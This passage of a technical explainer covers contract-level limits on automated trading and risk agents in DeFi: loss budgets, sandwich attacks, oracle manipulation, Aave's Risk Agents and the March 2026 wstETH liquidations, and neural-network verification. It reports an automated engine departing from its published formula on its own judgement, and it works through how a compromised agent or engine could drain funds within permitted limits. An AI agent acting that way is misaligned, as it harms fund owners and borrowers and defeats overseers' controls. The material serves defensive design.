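where δ is the largest permitted deviation. With δ = 1%, the swap in the attacker's pool fails because 9,091 tokens at $1 are worth far less than the required 99,000 USDC. Grove, a system that moves funds among lending pools and exchanges, lets an administrator set the maximum slippage (the shortfall against the expected price), so that its off-chain operator cannot loosen it. However, ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Grove ALM Controller Smart Contracts* (2025) found that this check did not work for one exchange, and the developers had to correct it.

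A third condition sets a floor F on the portfolio's value after execution:

V(after) ≥ F, where V = Σ (balance × price) − debts

A relative version requires V(after) ≥ (1 − ε) × V(before). Phylax Systems' *ERC4626SharePriceAssertion* applies this limit to shared funds by restricting how far the value per share can fall in one transaction. If both values use the same prices, the relative test measures only the loss from the transaction, whereas the absolute floor also depends on the market. If falling prices take the treasury below the floor, the contract blocks every later trade, so the owner needs an exception for sales that reduce risk, as with a drawdown filter.

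### Ten turnovers a day

An agent can pass all the relative checks and still lose a large amount through repetition. Suppose each swap may lose 1%, and the agent exchanges the whole treasury ten times a day, back and forth between USDC and another token. By evening the treasury is worth

100,000 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90,438 USDC

which is a daily loss of about 9.6%. Net outflow to outsiders' addresses is still zero. After thirty such days, only about 4,900 USDC remains.

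A cumulative loss budget stops this. The contract stores the total S of losses already counted in the period and requires

S + max(0, V(before) − V(after)) ≤ B

where B is the budget. The contract adds each loss to S but does not subtract gains, since otherwise a trade that only appeared profitable could restore the budget. For the treasury, the largest possible trading losses in USDC are:

| Limit | 1 day | 7 days | 30 days |
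|---|---|---|---|
| 1% per trade, ten turnovers a day | 9,562 | 50,516 | 95,096 |
| 0.5% per trade, ten turnovers a day | 4,889 | 29,593 | 77,771 |
| 1% per trade, plus a budget of 1,000 a day | 1,000 | 7,000 | 30,000 |

Adding the budget helps much more than halving the tolerance. Like a payment cap, a daily budget that resets at midnight allows two days' losses within minutes around midnight, and the owner may also need a monthly budget.

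Honest trades also use up the budget. If fees and price movement take 0.4% of each turnover, a budget of 1,000 USDC covers two turnovers of the treasury but not a third. Ghosh suggests making the budget grow with trading volume. This would block fewer honest trades, but a compromised agent could then enlarge its budget by trading more.

Enzyme offers a seven-day loss budget. According to Enzyme's *Policies*, a fund with a 10% tolerance can lose 10% immediately, after which the allowance refills at a constant rate over the week. A manager who uses the refill as it arrives can therefore lose about 19% in seven days. The rule covers trades through Enzyme's exchange connectors, except those on an approved list. Enzyme describes such rules as operational guardrails and does not claim that they restrain a malicious or compromised manager. According to its current risk page, managers can drain funds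 by default (Enzyme treats them as fully trusted). The budget alone is therefore not enough protection for an owner who gives an agent this role.

Enzyme has also built a separate contract that a manager can be required to act through. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Sulu Extensions XV Smart Contracts* (2024) explains that this contract tracks the fall in the fund's share price over a rolling period and blocks further calls once losses exceed a set tolerance. A designated person can also shut the contract down.

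Spark, whose code Grove's developers copied, is designed on the assumption that an attacker may fully control its off-chain operator. Its contracts must keep funds within the system and use rate limits to contain losses from repeated bad trades. If each trade loses at most a fraction τ of its value and total volume is at most Q a day, the daily loss is at most τ × Q. For the treasury, a tolerance of 1% and a daily volume limit of 100,000 USDC give a maximum daily loss of 1,000 USDC. This method avoids valuing the whole portfolio, but it also limits an honest agent to turning the treasury over once a day, however low its trading costs.

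### Losses to transaction ordering

Another trader can often profit from the price tolerance on an honest trade. On Ethereum, many transactions wait in a public queue, the mempool, before the network adds them to the ledger in a batch called a block. A trader who sees a large order in the mempool can buy before it and sell after it, which is called a sandwich attack.

Suppose a pool holds 1,000,000 USDC and 1,000,000 tokens. The agent wants to swap 10,000 USDC, for which the formula gives 9,901 tokens, and it accepts 1% less, or 9,802. Ignoring fees, the attack goes as follows:

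1. The attacker buys 5,037 tokens for 5,063 USDC, which raises the price.
2. The agent's swap returns 9,802 tokens, exactly its minimum, and raises the price further.
3. The attacker sells the 5,037 tokens for 5,164 USDC.

The attacker gains 101 USDC and the agent receives 99 fewer tokens, but the swap still satisfies its condition. *Towards a Theory of Maximal Extractable Value I* (2022) describes how an attacker chooses the size of the first trade to push the victim's price to its limit.

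An attacker's costs can make small orders unprofitable to attack. Version 2 of the exchange Uniswap charges 0.3% per swap, according to *Don't Let MEV Slip* (2023). In the example, the attacker would pay about 30 USDC in fees across the two trades. *How Much Must a Private Mempool Hide?* (2026) shows that an attack is profitable when the order exceeds roughly c/τ, where c is the attacker's execution cost and τ is the tolerance. With a cost of 100 USDC, the threshold is about 10,000 USDC at a tolerance of 1% and 20,000 USDC at 0.5%. An attacker who knows only an order's minimum size can use that minimum in the calculation, so hiding the exact amount may not help.

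A lower slippage tolerance leaves less for an attacker to take, but it makes more honest trades fail when the price moves normally. *High-Frequency Trading on Decentralized On-Chain Exchanges* (2020) points out that if everyone set the tolerance to zero, an exchange could execute only one trade per block. The agent can also split a large order into pieces too small to attack profitably, but it then pays more in network fees and waits longer.

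In one sandwich attack on 10 May 2025, a trader who swapped 0.83 ether for a token called RATO received about 157 million tokens instead of 167 million, or 5.8% fewer. The attacker made roughly $128 before fees. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) reports this case and an average of more than 4,400 sandwich attacks a day between October 2022 and September 2024.

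Traders can avoid the public queue by sending orders privately to the companies that assemble blocks. Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) measured how well this and similar protections worked on six blockchains over three years in *No Place to Hide*. They found 28.0 million attacks on Solana, with a net profit of about $345 million, and 30,607 on private Ethereum transactions, with a net profit of about $255,000. They found none on Arbitrum or Monad. About 63% of the attacked Ethereum transactions appeared in data from services that show private orders to selected traders, although this does not prove they leaked there.

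These counts exclude bots with fewer than 100 attacks and may include some traders whom a bot caught by accident. Private submission probably reduces the risk on Ethereum, but the owner has to trust whoever receives the order and should still treat the full tolerance as a possible loss.

Ghosh tested a searcher (a bot that looks for such opportunities) that could read the account's conditions before attacking. It took between $13,300 and $32,300 from each unprotected trade. With a 1% tolerance, it found no profitable attack in ten attempts, partly because it had to pay the pool's 0.3% fee twice. Ghosh notes that the outcome depends on trade size and pool size, and that an informed attacker can generally take up to about the tolerance.

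### Manipulated and stale prices

Every value check depends on the prices it uses. If the reference price comes from a single pool, an attacker can move it with a flash loan, a loan taken out and repaid within one transaction. An older page of Enzyme's *Known Risks & Mitigations* warns that flash loans make it cheap to manipulate the prices of even widely traded assets. Mistakes can have similar effects. Xia and colleagues cite a misconfigured oracle at the lending protocol Moonwell that led to a loss of $1.78 million.

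If the oracle price is stale, the check allows an extra loss about equal to the price error. Suppose the oracle still reports $100 for a token that has fallen to $95. With a 1% tolerance, the agent may pay $101 for it and lose about 6%. The loss budget uses the same price, so it also leaves out most of this loss.

*A Systematization of Knowledge on DeFi Vaults* (2026) recommends averaging prices over time, combining several sources, and rejecting prices that are too old. An average is harder to distort with a brief manipulation, but it lags behind a real fall. If the market drops 5% in a few minutes, a rule that blocks sales more than 1% below the old average will block every sale at the current market price, when the owner may most want to sell.

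In Ghosh's simulation, the guard approved 155 of 200 harmless transactions when trading moved pool prices away from a fixed oracle, compared with 183 when other traders kept the prices aligned. Because the guard also required each trade to pass at every price within 0.5% of the reference, it refused three honest swaps that cost 2.2% to 2.6%, below the 3% limit.

### Tokens that are hard to sell

The last traded price of a token is a poor guide to what a large holding would sell for. If the treasury holds 20,000 tokens that last traded at $1, a value floor based on that price treats them as worth 20,000 USDC. But if the only pool has 10,000 USDC and 10,000 tokens, selling them all brings in 6,667 USDC. A compromised agent could buy such tokens from an accomplice at the last price and pass both the reference check and the loss budget.

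The contract can instead value a holding at what the pool would pay for it, using reserves averaged over time so that nobody can inflate them briefly. This undervalues holdings that the agent could sell gradually. The contract can also set smaller limits for less liquid tokens, as *DeFi Security* (2023) proposes for withdrawals. *Multiblock MEV opportunities & protections in dynamic AMMs* (2024) suggests that pools refuse trades above a share of their reserves, such as 20%. That may protect the pool, but a trader who adds 20% to one reserve still gets about 17% less than the starting price. Keeping this loss below 1% requires orders of about 1% of the reserve or less.

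The simplest remedy is to ban tokens without a reliable price, as Enzyme allows fund owners to do. Ghosh's guard blocks any movement of such tokens. The agent then cannot buy new tokens, even when buying them would be worthwhile, or sell any that the account already holds.

### Debts

A check of token balances alone can miss losses of borrowed money. In one transaction, an agent could borrow 20,000 USDC against collateral it had deposited earlier and lose the borrowed USDC in a bad swap. The account's token balances would be the same before and after, but it would owe 20,000 USDC more. The contract therefore has to subtract debts and count collateral held elsewhere, which requires reliable code for every lending protocol the agent uses.

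Debt also magnifies permitted losses. If borrowed money finances two thirds of a portfolio, a 1% loss on the whole portfolio costs the owner 3% of their own money. If the oracle overstates the collateral's value, the account may appear solvent when it is not. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) warns that this delays liquidations while bad debt accumulates.

Positions outside the main account create another gap. ChainSecurity's *Enzyme Protocol v4 Sulu* raises the concern that a manager could temporarily deactivate such a position to make the fund appear to be worth less. An agent might then reactivate it in the same transaction as a bad trade, and the returning value would hide the loss. The owner can forbid outside positions, but then the agent cannot use them to borrow or earn interest.

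### Several blockchains

Atomic reversal works only within one blockchain. If the agent sends 30,000 USDC from Ethereum to another chain, the Ethereum contract can verify that the money has left but cannot verify in the same transaction that it has arrived. Counting the transfer as a loss blocks legitimate bridge transfers, as happens with Ghosh's guard. If the contract instead counts the money as still owned, it must rely on a later report from the other chain, and the contracts on the two chains may briefly count the same funds twice.

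Grove's contracts fix the recipient on each destination chain and limit how much the operator can send there. The owner also needs a separate loss budget on each chain, and the total possible loss is the sum of these budgets. To keep the total at 1,000 USDC a day across four chains, the owner can allow only 250 on each. The agent may then have to abandon a useful trade on one chain while the budgets on the other three go unused.

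### Several agents selling together

Agents that each obey their own limits can together cause a large loss. Suppose ten agents each hold 55,000 of the same token, and the main pool has 1,000,000 tokens and 1,000,000 USDC. Bad news leads each agent to sell 5,000 tokens, one after another. Ignoring fees, each sale returns about 0.5% less than the pool's price just before it, which is well within a 1% tolerance. But the ten sales together lower the price by 9.3%, so the 500,000 tokens the agents still hold lose about 46,500 USDC in recorded value.

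If the reference price follows the pool's price, the contract allows every sale. If it comes from a slower average, the contract refuses the later sales, and agents that were slow to react cannot sell. The loss on the tokens they still hold does not count towards any agent's budget, because it comes from other agents' trades.

When one owner runs all ten agents, the remedy is to make them trade through one account with a shared loss budget and a shared limit on sales of each token. The drawback is that one faulty agent can use up the allowance and stop the other nine from trading. Ghosh's budget covers one session at a time, so it would need changes to work across agents. When the agents have different owners, no single account can enforce a joint limit. Each owner can keep holdings small relative to the pool, but that means giving up profitable positions while remaining exposed to everyone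 else's sales.

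## Limits on changes to protocol parameters

If an agent can adjust a lending pool's settings, the protocol has to restrict those changes directly, because payment caps and loss budgets do not restrain them.

The main working example is Aave, whose token holders vote on most changes. For routine changes, contracts called Risk Stewards let approved specialists adjust certain settings within fixed limits without a vote. *Chaos Risk Agents* (2025), by Chaos Labs and BGD Labs, proposed a common framework for automating such changes, and token holders backed it in a vote that November. At the time, Chaos Labs calculated many of Aave's risk settings and BGD Labs checked changes for technical errors.

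Despite its name, a Risk Agent on Aave is a small contract that checks proposed parameter changes. Separate software, called the engine, calculates what to propose.

### From recommendation to setting

Suppose the engine calculates that the second slope for USDC loans should rise from 10% to 11%. The change then goes through four steps:

1. The engine, which runs on ordinary servers, publishes the recommendation to a contract called a risk oracle.
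2. The Agent Hub, a contract that serves all the agent contracts on one blockchain, reads the recommendation. It stops the update if the recommendation has expired or has already taken effect, if too little time has passed since the last change, or if someone has triggered an emergency stop.
3. The Hub calls the agent contract for this type of setting. That contract compares the new value with the current one and rejects the update if the difference is too large.
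4. If the update passes, the agent contract writes the new value into Aave.

The agent contract holds the permission to change the setting, so the engine cannot skip the checks. According to Chaos Labs' *Chaos Agents*, the Hub can let the public trigger updates, because they can trigger only updates that pass the checks. The people who can alter the checks must be trusted far more. An agent contract's administrator can widen its range or shorten its delay, the Hub's owner can replace the agent contract, and whoever controls upgrades can replace the Hub's code. On Aave, the token holders' governance system holds the top role.

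Chaos Labs did not publish the engine's code, so outsiders don't know whether it includes a neural network. The published specification for its interest-rate component is a short formula. LlamaRisk, another firm that advises Aave on risk, complained in its *Post-Mortem* (2026) that no outside party could verify what code had run. The agent contract only compares the current value with the proposed one, so a trained policy, such as the one in *Auto.gov*, would face the same limits as a formula or a person.

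### The limits in mid-2026

People can also submit changes by hand through a Risk Steward, which has the same kinds of limits. LlamaRisk's *Risk Stewards Cooldown Reduction & Umbrella Pauser Role Reassignment* (2026) lists the maximum change allowed for each setting and the minimum delay before anyone can change that setting again for the same token.

A supply cap limits how much of a token users can deposit, and a borrow cap limits how much they can borrow. The loan-to-value ratio limits the size of a new loan. The liquidation threshold is the somewhat higher ratio of debt to collateral at which liquidation becomes possible. E-Mode raises both ratios for borrowers whose collateral's price closely follows that of what they borrow. The last column shows how far each setting could move in 30 days if every change were as large as possible.

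| Setting | Largest change | Delay | Possible move in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply cap, borrow cap | 100% of current value | 72 hours | 1,024-fold increase |
| Loan-to-value ratio, liquidation threshold | 0.5 points | 72 hours | 5 points |
| E-Mode liquidation threshold | 0.1 points | 72 hours | 1 point |
| Base rate, first slope | 1 point | 72 hours | 10 points |
| Second slope | 20 points | 72 hours | 200 points |
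| Target utilisation | 3 points | 72 hours | 30 points |
| Price cap for staked tokens | 5% of current value | 72 hours | 63% up or 40% down |
| Price cap for stablecoins | 0.5% of current value | 72 hours | about 5% either way |

LlamaRisk proposed cutting the delay to 36 hours for both caps and for the four interest-rate settings. It had recently lowered many caps to just above the amounts in use, so that Aave would lose less if a token failed. But a rise in honest demand soon hit the cap, and the 72-hour delay then blocked a second increase.

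It is unclear whether the proposal passed. It needed two votes, but its forum discussion closed after a supportive comment, with no record of either vote. In June 2026, LlamaRisk repeated the 36-hour figure in a broader proposal, the *Aave Risk Framework* (2026), whose discussion also records no vote.

### How far small steps can go

As with the small steps in *Auto.gov*, a limit on each change restricts how fast a setting moves, but not how far. Percentage limits also compound. If x₀ is the starting value and each of n steps can raise it by at most a fraction r, then

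xₙ ≤ x₀ × (1 + r)ⁿ

With a 72-hour delay, ten steps take 30 days. A supply cap that doubles at each step grows by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so a cap of 1 million tokens becomes more than a billion. With a 36-hour delay, twenty steps fit into the same period and the factor is 2²⁰, or about a million. As LlamaRisk pointed out, its proposal left the limit on each step unchanged, but the shorter delay would make the limit on a month's growth about a thousand times looser.

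Supply caps limit how much a pool can lose if a token turns out to be worthless. Suppose an attacker finds a way to create unlimited units of a token, deposits them at their old price and borrows USDC against them. If the supply cap allows deposits worth 1 million USDC and the loan-to-value ratio is 70%, the pool can lose at most 700,000 USDC. Doubling the cap twice raises that to 2.8 million USDC. Raising the cap does no immediate harm, so the added risk can go unnoticed. An April 2026 proposal, *Risk Stewards: Supply and Borrow Cap Adjustments on Aave V3*, recommended lowering caps that were far above actual deposits, because one large deposit could use up the remaining room between two rounds of monitoring.

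Repeated increases are also normal in running the protocol. On 21 May 2026, LlamaRisk doubled the supply cap for the cbETH token on the Base blockchain from 7,500 to 15,000 (*Risk Stewards*, 2026). By 25 June the cap stood at 29,900, and LlamaRisk raised it again to 39,900, more than five times its level five weeks earlier. Nothing suggests that these increases were mistaken, but the step limit would have let a faulty engine make the same changes.

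Ten half-point steps can change the loan-to-value ratio by 5 points. The liquidation threshold can move at the same speed, and changes to it affect people who have already borrowed. If a borrower has collateral worth 10,000 USDC, a debt of 7,600 USDC and a threshold of 80%, each half-point cut lowers the permitted debt by 50 USDC. After nine cuts, which take less than a month, the permitted debt is 7,550 USDC and anyone may liquidate the loan.

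A much smaller limit on each change can allow almost as much total movement if changes can happen more often. The automated engine could change the second slope for USDC by at most 2 points at a time, a tenth of the manual limit, but it could do so every 8 hours. Over 30 days, it could move the slope by up to 180 points, compared with up to 200 through manual changes.

### Fixed floors and ceilings

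To limit how far a setting can go, the contract needs a fixed floor L and ceiling H as well as the step limit. If x is the current value and d is the largest permitted step, it accepts a new value x′ only if

max(L, x − d) ≤ x′ ≤ min(H, x + d)

A setting that starts between L and H then stays there after any number of updates, a property called an invariant. If the liquidation threshold in the example can never go below 78%, permitted debt never falls below 7,800 USDC, and the borrower who owes 7,600 is safe from any sequence of threshold changes. The floor limits how bad a problem can get if nobody notices it, and the step limit is still useful because it gives people time to notice.

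However, ceilings also hinder legitimate growth. If Aave had set a ceiling for cbETH at four times the cap of 21 May, the increase on 25 June would have needed a vote. A compromise is to add a limit over a longer period, such as a fourfold increase in any 90 days, much as an owner might combine daily and monthly spending caps. The cap could still drift upward, but more slowly.

A floor or ceiling is also only as strong as the component that enforces it, as a dispute on Aave in February 2026 showed.

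### The interest-rate engine in February 2026

The dispute concerned loans of WETH, which is ether in token form, on Aave's main Ethereum market. On Aave, the second slope is the total number of points that the borrowing rate gains between target utilisation and 100%. For WETH, Aave had kept it at 20%. Chaos Labs' engine was supposed to start lower and raise it gradually whenever utilisation U stayed above the target U*:

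new slope = old slope × exp(k × φ × Δt), where φ = (U − U*) / (1 − U*)

Here k sets the speed and Δt is the time since the last calculation. Once utilisation fell below the target, the slope would shrink again. According to the specification, the slope would always stay between a minimum and a maximum, and Chaos Labs had described 8% as the minimum when it set the starting value for WETH.

LlamaRisk's *Retro* (2026) compared this specification with what happened. On 6 February, utilisation rose above its 92% target. Six hours later, with utilisation at 95.42%, the engine cut the slope from 8% to 6.5%, although the formula specified an increase. The cut lowered the borrowing rate from about 5.8% to 5.1%. The first increase came 14 hours later, and the slope peaked at 9.75%.

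The same day, Chaos Labs raised the target by hand by only 2 points, to 94%. Utilisation was 93.82% at the time, so the second slope stopped applying and the borrowing rate fell from about 4.6% to 2.4%.

A worse shortage followed on 14 February, when one account withdrew about 69,000 WETH, worth $139 million, and utilisation reached 99.85% that night. Depositors could withdraw almost nothing until borrowers repaid. The second slope was 6.73% by then, which capped the rate at 9.18% at full utilisation. With the old slope of 20%, the rate could have reached 22.45%. The slope stayed below 8% for 125 consecutive hours.

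Chaos Labs replied in the same discussion and denied that the engine had departed from its specification. It said that 8% was a starting value that the protocol did not enforce as a minimum. It had cut the slope deliberately because returns on staked ether were falling, and a sudden rise in borrowing costs could have pushed many leveraged borrowers to sell at once. It attributed the long gaps between updates to the delay limit and to a rule that skipped very small changes. Chaos Labs also noted that the high utilisation had caused no bad debt (loans that collateral no longer covers), and it promised more reporting. Another participant then asked again for a full timeline and the exact values in use, but no further answer appears in the discussion.

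Chaos Labs may well have been right about the economics. But if it cut the slope on its own judgement, the published formula did not determine the slope, which was LlamaRisk's main complaint. The delay limit of 4 points every 8 hours does not explain the weak response either, because it would have let the engine go from 8% to 20% in three steps over 16 hours.

Every change to the slope was within the contract's limits. A range check can only reject changes, so it cannot make the engine respond to a shortage. If failing to respond is dangerous, the setting needs a safe value that works without updates, as the old fixed slope did.

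Aave later tightened the limit for WETH to 1.5 points every 8 hours, according to the *Risk Agents maintenance proposal*. A faulty engine can now do less harm with each update, but raising the slope from 8% to 20% in an emergency would take eight updates over 56 hours.

### The liquidations of 10 March 2026

The same maintenance proposal activated a new automated component that adjusted price caps. Its first update triggered the wrongful liquidations of 10 March.

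The update concerned wstETH, a token that represents staked ether, which is ether that its owners have locked up to help secure Ethereum. Staking earns rewards, so the amount of ether behind each wstETH slowly rises. In March it was about 1.229. Many people deposit wstETH on Aave and borrow ether against it. If an attacker could make this exchange rate look higher than it was, they could borrow more than their collateral was worth, so Aave caps the rate:

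cap = R × (1 + g × (t − t₀))

rate used = min(live rate, cap)

R is a past exchange rate that the contract stores, t₀ is its date, t is the current time, and g is the maximum yearly growth that Aave allows. Time is in years.

The stored rate R was more than a year out of date. The engine calculated that R should rise to 1.2282, the exchange rate seven days earlier, and that t₀ should be set to that day. This required a 6.1% increase in R, but the contract allowed at most 3% every three days. The update therefore raised R by only 3% but still moved t₀ forward by the full amount. As a result, the cap lost more than a year of accumulated growth and gained only 3% from the increase in R.

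The table reconstructs the calculation, assuming that g was 9% and the old date was 400 days in the past. The result is close to the reported cap of 1.1939.

| | Stored rate R | Age of the date | Cap | Compared with the live rate of 1.229 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.158 | 400 days | 1.27 | Above |
| Intended update | 1.228 | 7 days | 1.230 | Just above |
| Actual update | 1.192 | 7 days | 1.194 | About 2.85% below |

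The update would have been harmless without the step limit, which applied to only one of two values that made sense only together. If the contract had rejected the whole update, the old cap would have stayed above the live rate. Part of a correct action can be worse than no action, and a safety filter that shrinks an invoice payment to fit a spending cap causes a similar problem.

A 2.85% fall was enough to affect borrowers who used E-Mode. Suppose a borrower had 100 wstETH, worth 122.9 ether, and a liquidation threshold of 95%. They could safely owe up to 116.8 ether. At the capped rate, Aave valued the collateral at 119.4 ether, and the limit fell to 113.4. Anyone could then liquidate a borrower who owed 115 ether, although the market had not moved. The *Risk Agents maintenance proposal* notes that two of Aave's markets on Ethereum, Core and Prime, share this price feed, so the update affected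 both.

Liquidators took about 10,938 wstETH, worth roughly $26 million, from 34 accounts, according to The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026). They gained about 499 ether. The borrowers lost much less than $26 million overall because the liquidators repaid debts in exchange. LlamaRisk's *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management* (2026) later put the borrowers' losses at about $1.03 million and counted 47 liquidations over more than four hours. The same account can be liquidated more than once, so this count is consistent with the figure of 34 accounts.

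The incident left Aave with no bad debt. The error undervalued the collateral, so the pool's loans remained fully covered and the borrowers suffered the whole loss. To compensate them, Aave's service providers planned to use 141.5 ether recovered from the liquidators' profits and up to 345 ether from Aave's treasury.

### What went wrong and how to fix it

Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* and LlamaRisk's agree on how the cap fell but draw different conclusions. Chaos Labs accepted responsibility for operating the engine and called the failure a narrow edge case. The price cap had worked for about two years, and the mismatch could arise only because nobody had refreshed the stored rate for so long. In normal use, the rate for wstETH rises by 0.06–0.08% a week, far below the 3% limit.

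LlamaRisk blamed the engine for producing an update that did not fit a fixed, well-known rule of the contract, and pointed out that the failure was entirely predictable. Running the update on a copy of the blockchain, or simply comparing the new cap with the live rate, would have revealed the problem before anyone lost money. LlamaRisk had an interest in this argument, since it was asking for a larger role in approving changes and later took over Chaos Labs' work. Even so, it is hard to dispute that a new component's first update should have been tested this way. A stale starting value is also to be expected when automation replaces occasional manual updates.

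Chaos Labs planned several fixes:

- If a setting needs many steps to reach its target, people will step in and make the change under supervision.
- If the engine cannot raise the stored rate in full, it will choose an older date to match. In the reconstruction above, a stored rate of 1.192 needs a date about 129 days in the past to give the intended cap of 1.230.
- Before publishing an update, the engine will check that the new cap is above the current exchange rate plus some room for growth.

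The new date calculation and the final check should prevent a repeat of the accident, but both run in the engine, so they guarantee nothing if the engine is faulty or someone has taken it over. Chaos Labs said it and BGD Labs were also discussing further checks in the contracts.

Some users suggested that the contracts should pause liquidations if the price falls abnormally. Chaos Labs objected that the cap must be able to fall below the live rate, because that is how it blocks a manipulated rate. This is a fair objection to a rule that runs all the time, but it applies less to a check that runs only when someone changes a setting. The agent contract could calculate min(live rate, cap) before and after an update, and reject the update if the result falls by more than 0.1%. On 10 March, it would have compared 1.229 with 1.194 and rejected the update. During a real manipulation, the old cap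 would continue to limit the price.

LlamaRisk asked to become a required signer for manual changes and to review Chaos Labs' tests in private. It also recommended reviewing every automated component before Aave gives it any authority.

### Testing the worst permitted update

The central question in LlamaRisk's proposed review is what would happen if the engine submitted the most extreme update that its limits allow. This is useful for any learned agent because the answer does not depend on how the agent works. The reviewer needs only the contract's rules and the protocol's current state. In symbols, the reviewer looks for

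max over u in F(s) of harm(u, s)

where s is the current state, F(s) is the set of updates that the contract would accept in that state, and harm measures the damage, such as the value of the loans that become open to liquidation. An update u includes every value that the engine can change at once. Looking at R and t₀ separately would have missed the problem of 10 March.

Chaos Labs' fixes do not pass this test. Suppose the stored rate is up to date at 1.229. A compromised engine could lower it by 3% and attach today's date, which would put the cap at 1.192 and cause slightly more damage than the real incident. Three days later, it could repeat this and leave the price about 6% too low. This assumes the 3% limit applies to decreases as well as increases, as the wording "relative change" in the maintenance proposal suggests.

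The interest-rate engine can do much less harm in one update. It can raise a USDC borrower's rate by at most 2 points, which on a loan of 100,000 USDC costs under 2 USDC before the next update 8 hours later. Interest builds up slowly, so people have time to correct a mistake. A 3% cut in a collateral price, however, can lead to liquidations within minutes, and a delay between updates does not reduce the harm from the first one.

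The test also shows why a tighter limit isn't always safer. Chaos Labs said it chose 3% because the same limit had to suit many tokens, some of which grow faster than wstETH. The contracts allow a separate limit for each token, so Aave could have given wstETH a limit of 0.5%, still several times its normal weekly growth. This would protect against a deliberate cut, but it would have made things worse on 10 March, because the stored rate would have risen by only 0.5% while the date moved forward in full, leaving the cap about 5% below the live rate.

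Permitted changes to different settings can also add up. Suppose one engine controls both the price cap and an ordinary liquidation threshold of 80%. For collateral worth 10,000 USDC, lowering the threshold by half a percentage point reduces the permitted debt from 8,000 to 7,950 USDC. If the price also falls by 3%, the permitted debt drops to about 7,710 USDC (9,700 × 79.5%). Aave's delays apply to each setting and each token separately, so they do not prevent this combined reduction. A reviewer should also repeat the calculation for as many steps as the engine could take before someone stopped it.

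### Venus

Venus, another lending protocol, uses its step limits to determine which changes people review rather than to cap their size. Under the initial settings in *Risk Stewards - Deployment Parameters Recommendation*, a proposal on its forum, changes within the limit take effect immediately. Larger changes wait six hours and then need an approved person to execute them.

Supply and borrow caps can rise by 50% a day without review. The proposal gives the example of a cap that grows from 1 million to about 3.4 million in three days, and argues that people would notice in time. If nobody did, the cap could grow about 190,000-fold in 30 days. Percentage limits also prevent the engine from opening borrowing in a market where Venus has not allowed it, because a borrow cap of zero stays at zero after any percentage increase.

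The worst permitted update looks more serious for collateral factors. Venus would let the engine change them by up to 5% of their current value every 48 hours without review. According to the proposal, a cut of 2 percentage points in a large market can push leveraged borrowers into liquidation. For a collateral factor of 0.80, the 5% limit would allow a cut of 4 points, twice that size, with no waiting period.

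Each interest rate update on Venus replaces the whole contract that calculates the rates. Since there is no single number to compare, no update counts as small, and every update has to wait.

### After Chaos Labs

Chaos Labs left Aave in April 2026, saying it had been losing money on the work for three years and disagreed with Aave about how to manage risk. Its engines have published nothing since 8 April, according to LlamaRisk, which now makes recommendations itself. Manual changes need signatures from both LlamaRisk and Aave Labs, the company that develops the protocol. Blockworks' *Aave Token Transparency Filing*, which covers events up to October 2026, still lists LlamaRisk as the risk provider.

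People therefore took over the settings that Aave's best-known automated system used to change. LlamaRisk said it would propose removing the old engines' access to the contracts. This is worth doing even though the engines no longer send updates, because anyone who obtained their publishing keys could otherwise submit changes as large as the limits allow.

LlamaRisk plans new automated engines that Aave would own and could inspect. Under its *Aave Risk Framework*, the engines could lower caps and freeze markets on their own, but only people could raise caps or lift a freeze. For caps, this is much stronger than a step limit, because the cap can never exceed the last value that people approved, however many updates an engine sends.

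The rule works because lowering a cap does not affect existing loans. It would not work for every setting. Lowering a price cap or a liquidation threshold also makes the pool safer in one sense, but it can cause liquidations, as it did on 10 March. Each setting therefore needs its own decision about which direction of change, if any, is safe to automate.

False alarms also cause harm. Under Aave's manual limits, one step can cut a cap almost to zero but can at most double it. If an engine wrongly cut a cap from 1 million tokens to 1, the Risk Steward would need 20 doublings to restore it. That would take about two months with a 72-hour delay or one month with a 36-hour delay, unless token holders voted to restore it sooner.

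## Formal verification of the network and of the limiting contract

Every limit described so far relies on code that works as its designer intended. Testing checks that code on some inputs, while formal verification proves a statement about all inputs. For a learned agent, there are two such statements, one about the network and one about the contract that limits it, and people often confuse them.

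The first is about the network. If f is the function that the network computes, X is a region of inputs and Y is a set of acceptable outputs, the theorem is

f(x) is in Y for every x in X

The second is about the contract that limits the agent. If I is an invariant, the theorem is

I(s) is true in every state s that any sequence of calls, by any callers, can reach

Suppose a network proposes changes to a borrowing rate, and someone has proved that it never proposes a change of more than 1 percentage point. An attacker who steals the key for submitting changes can still submit a 50-point change, because the attacker doesn't use the network. The proof also stops applying if the owner retrains the network. A proof that the limiting contract rejects any change above 1 point still holds in both cases, but it doesn't show that the permitted changes are sensible.

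### Bounding a network's output

Many networks are built from a simple function called ReLU, which replaces negative values by zero. Here is a tiny network with one input and two ReLUs:

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), with x in [−1, 1]

Suppose y is a rate change in percentage points, and the owner wants a proof that y never exceeds 1.5. When x is negative, the second term is zero, so y = x + 1, which lies between 0 and 1. When x is zero or more, y = (x + 1) − x = 1. The true range is therefore [0, 1], so the limit holds.

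Nobody can work through a large network by hand like this, so a verifier calculates bounds instead. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, passes a range through each operation in turn:

1. x + 1 lies in [0, 2], so ReLU(x + 1) does too.
2. ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1].
3. The difference is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

The result, [−1, 2], contains every possible output but is too wide to prove the limit of 1.5. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as if they could vary separately, so it gives an upper bound of 2, which the output could reach only if x were 1 in the first term and zero or less in the second.

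Linear relaxation keeps the connection between them by bounding each ReLU with straight lines in x. Since x + 1 is never negative here, ReLU(x + 1) equals x + 1. The other term, ReLU(x), is never below the line x and never above the line (x + 1)/2, which joins its two endpoints. Therefore

y ≤ (x + 1) − x = 1

y ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2 ≥ 0

This gives the exact range. The bound ReLU(x) ≥ 0 is also valid but would give only y ≤ x + 1 ≤ 2, so the choice of line matters. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts its lines automatically to tighten the result, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

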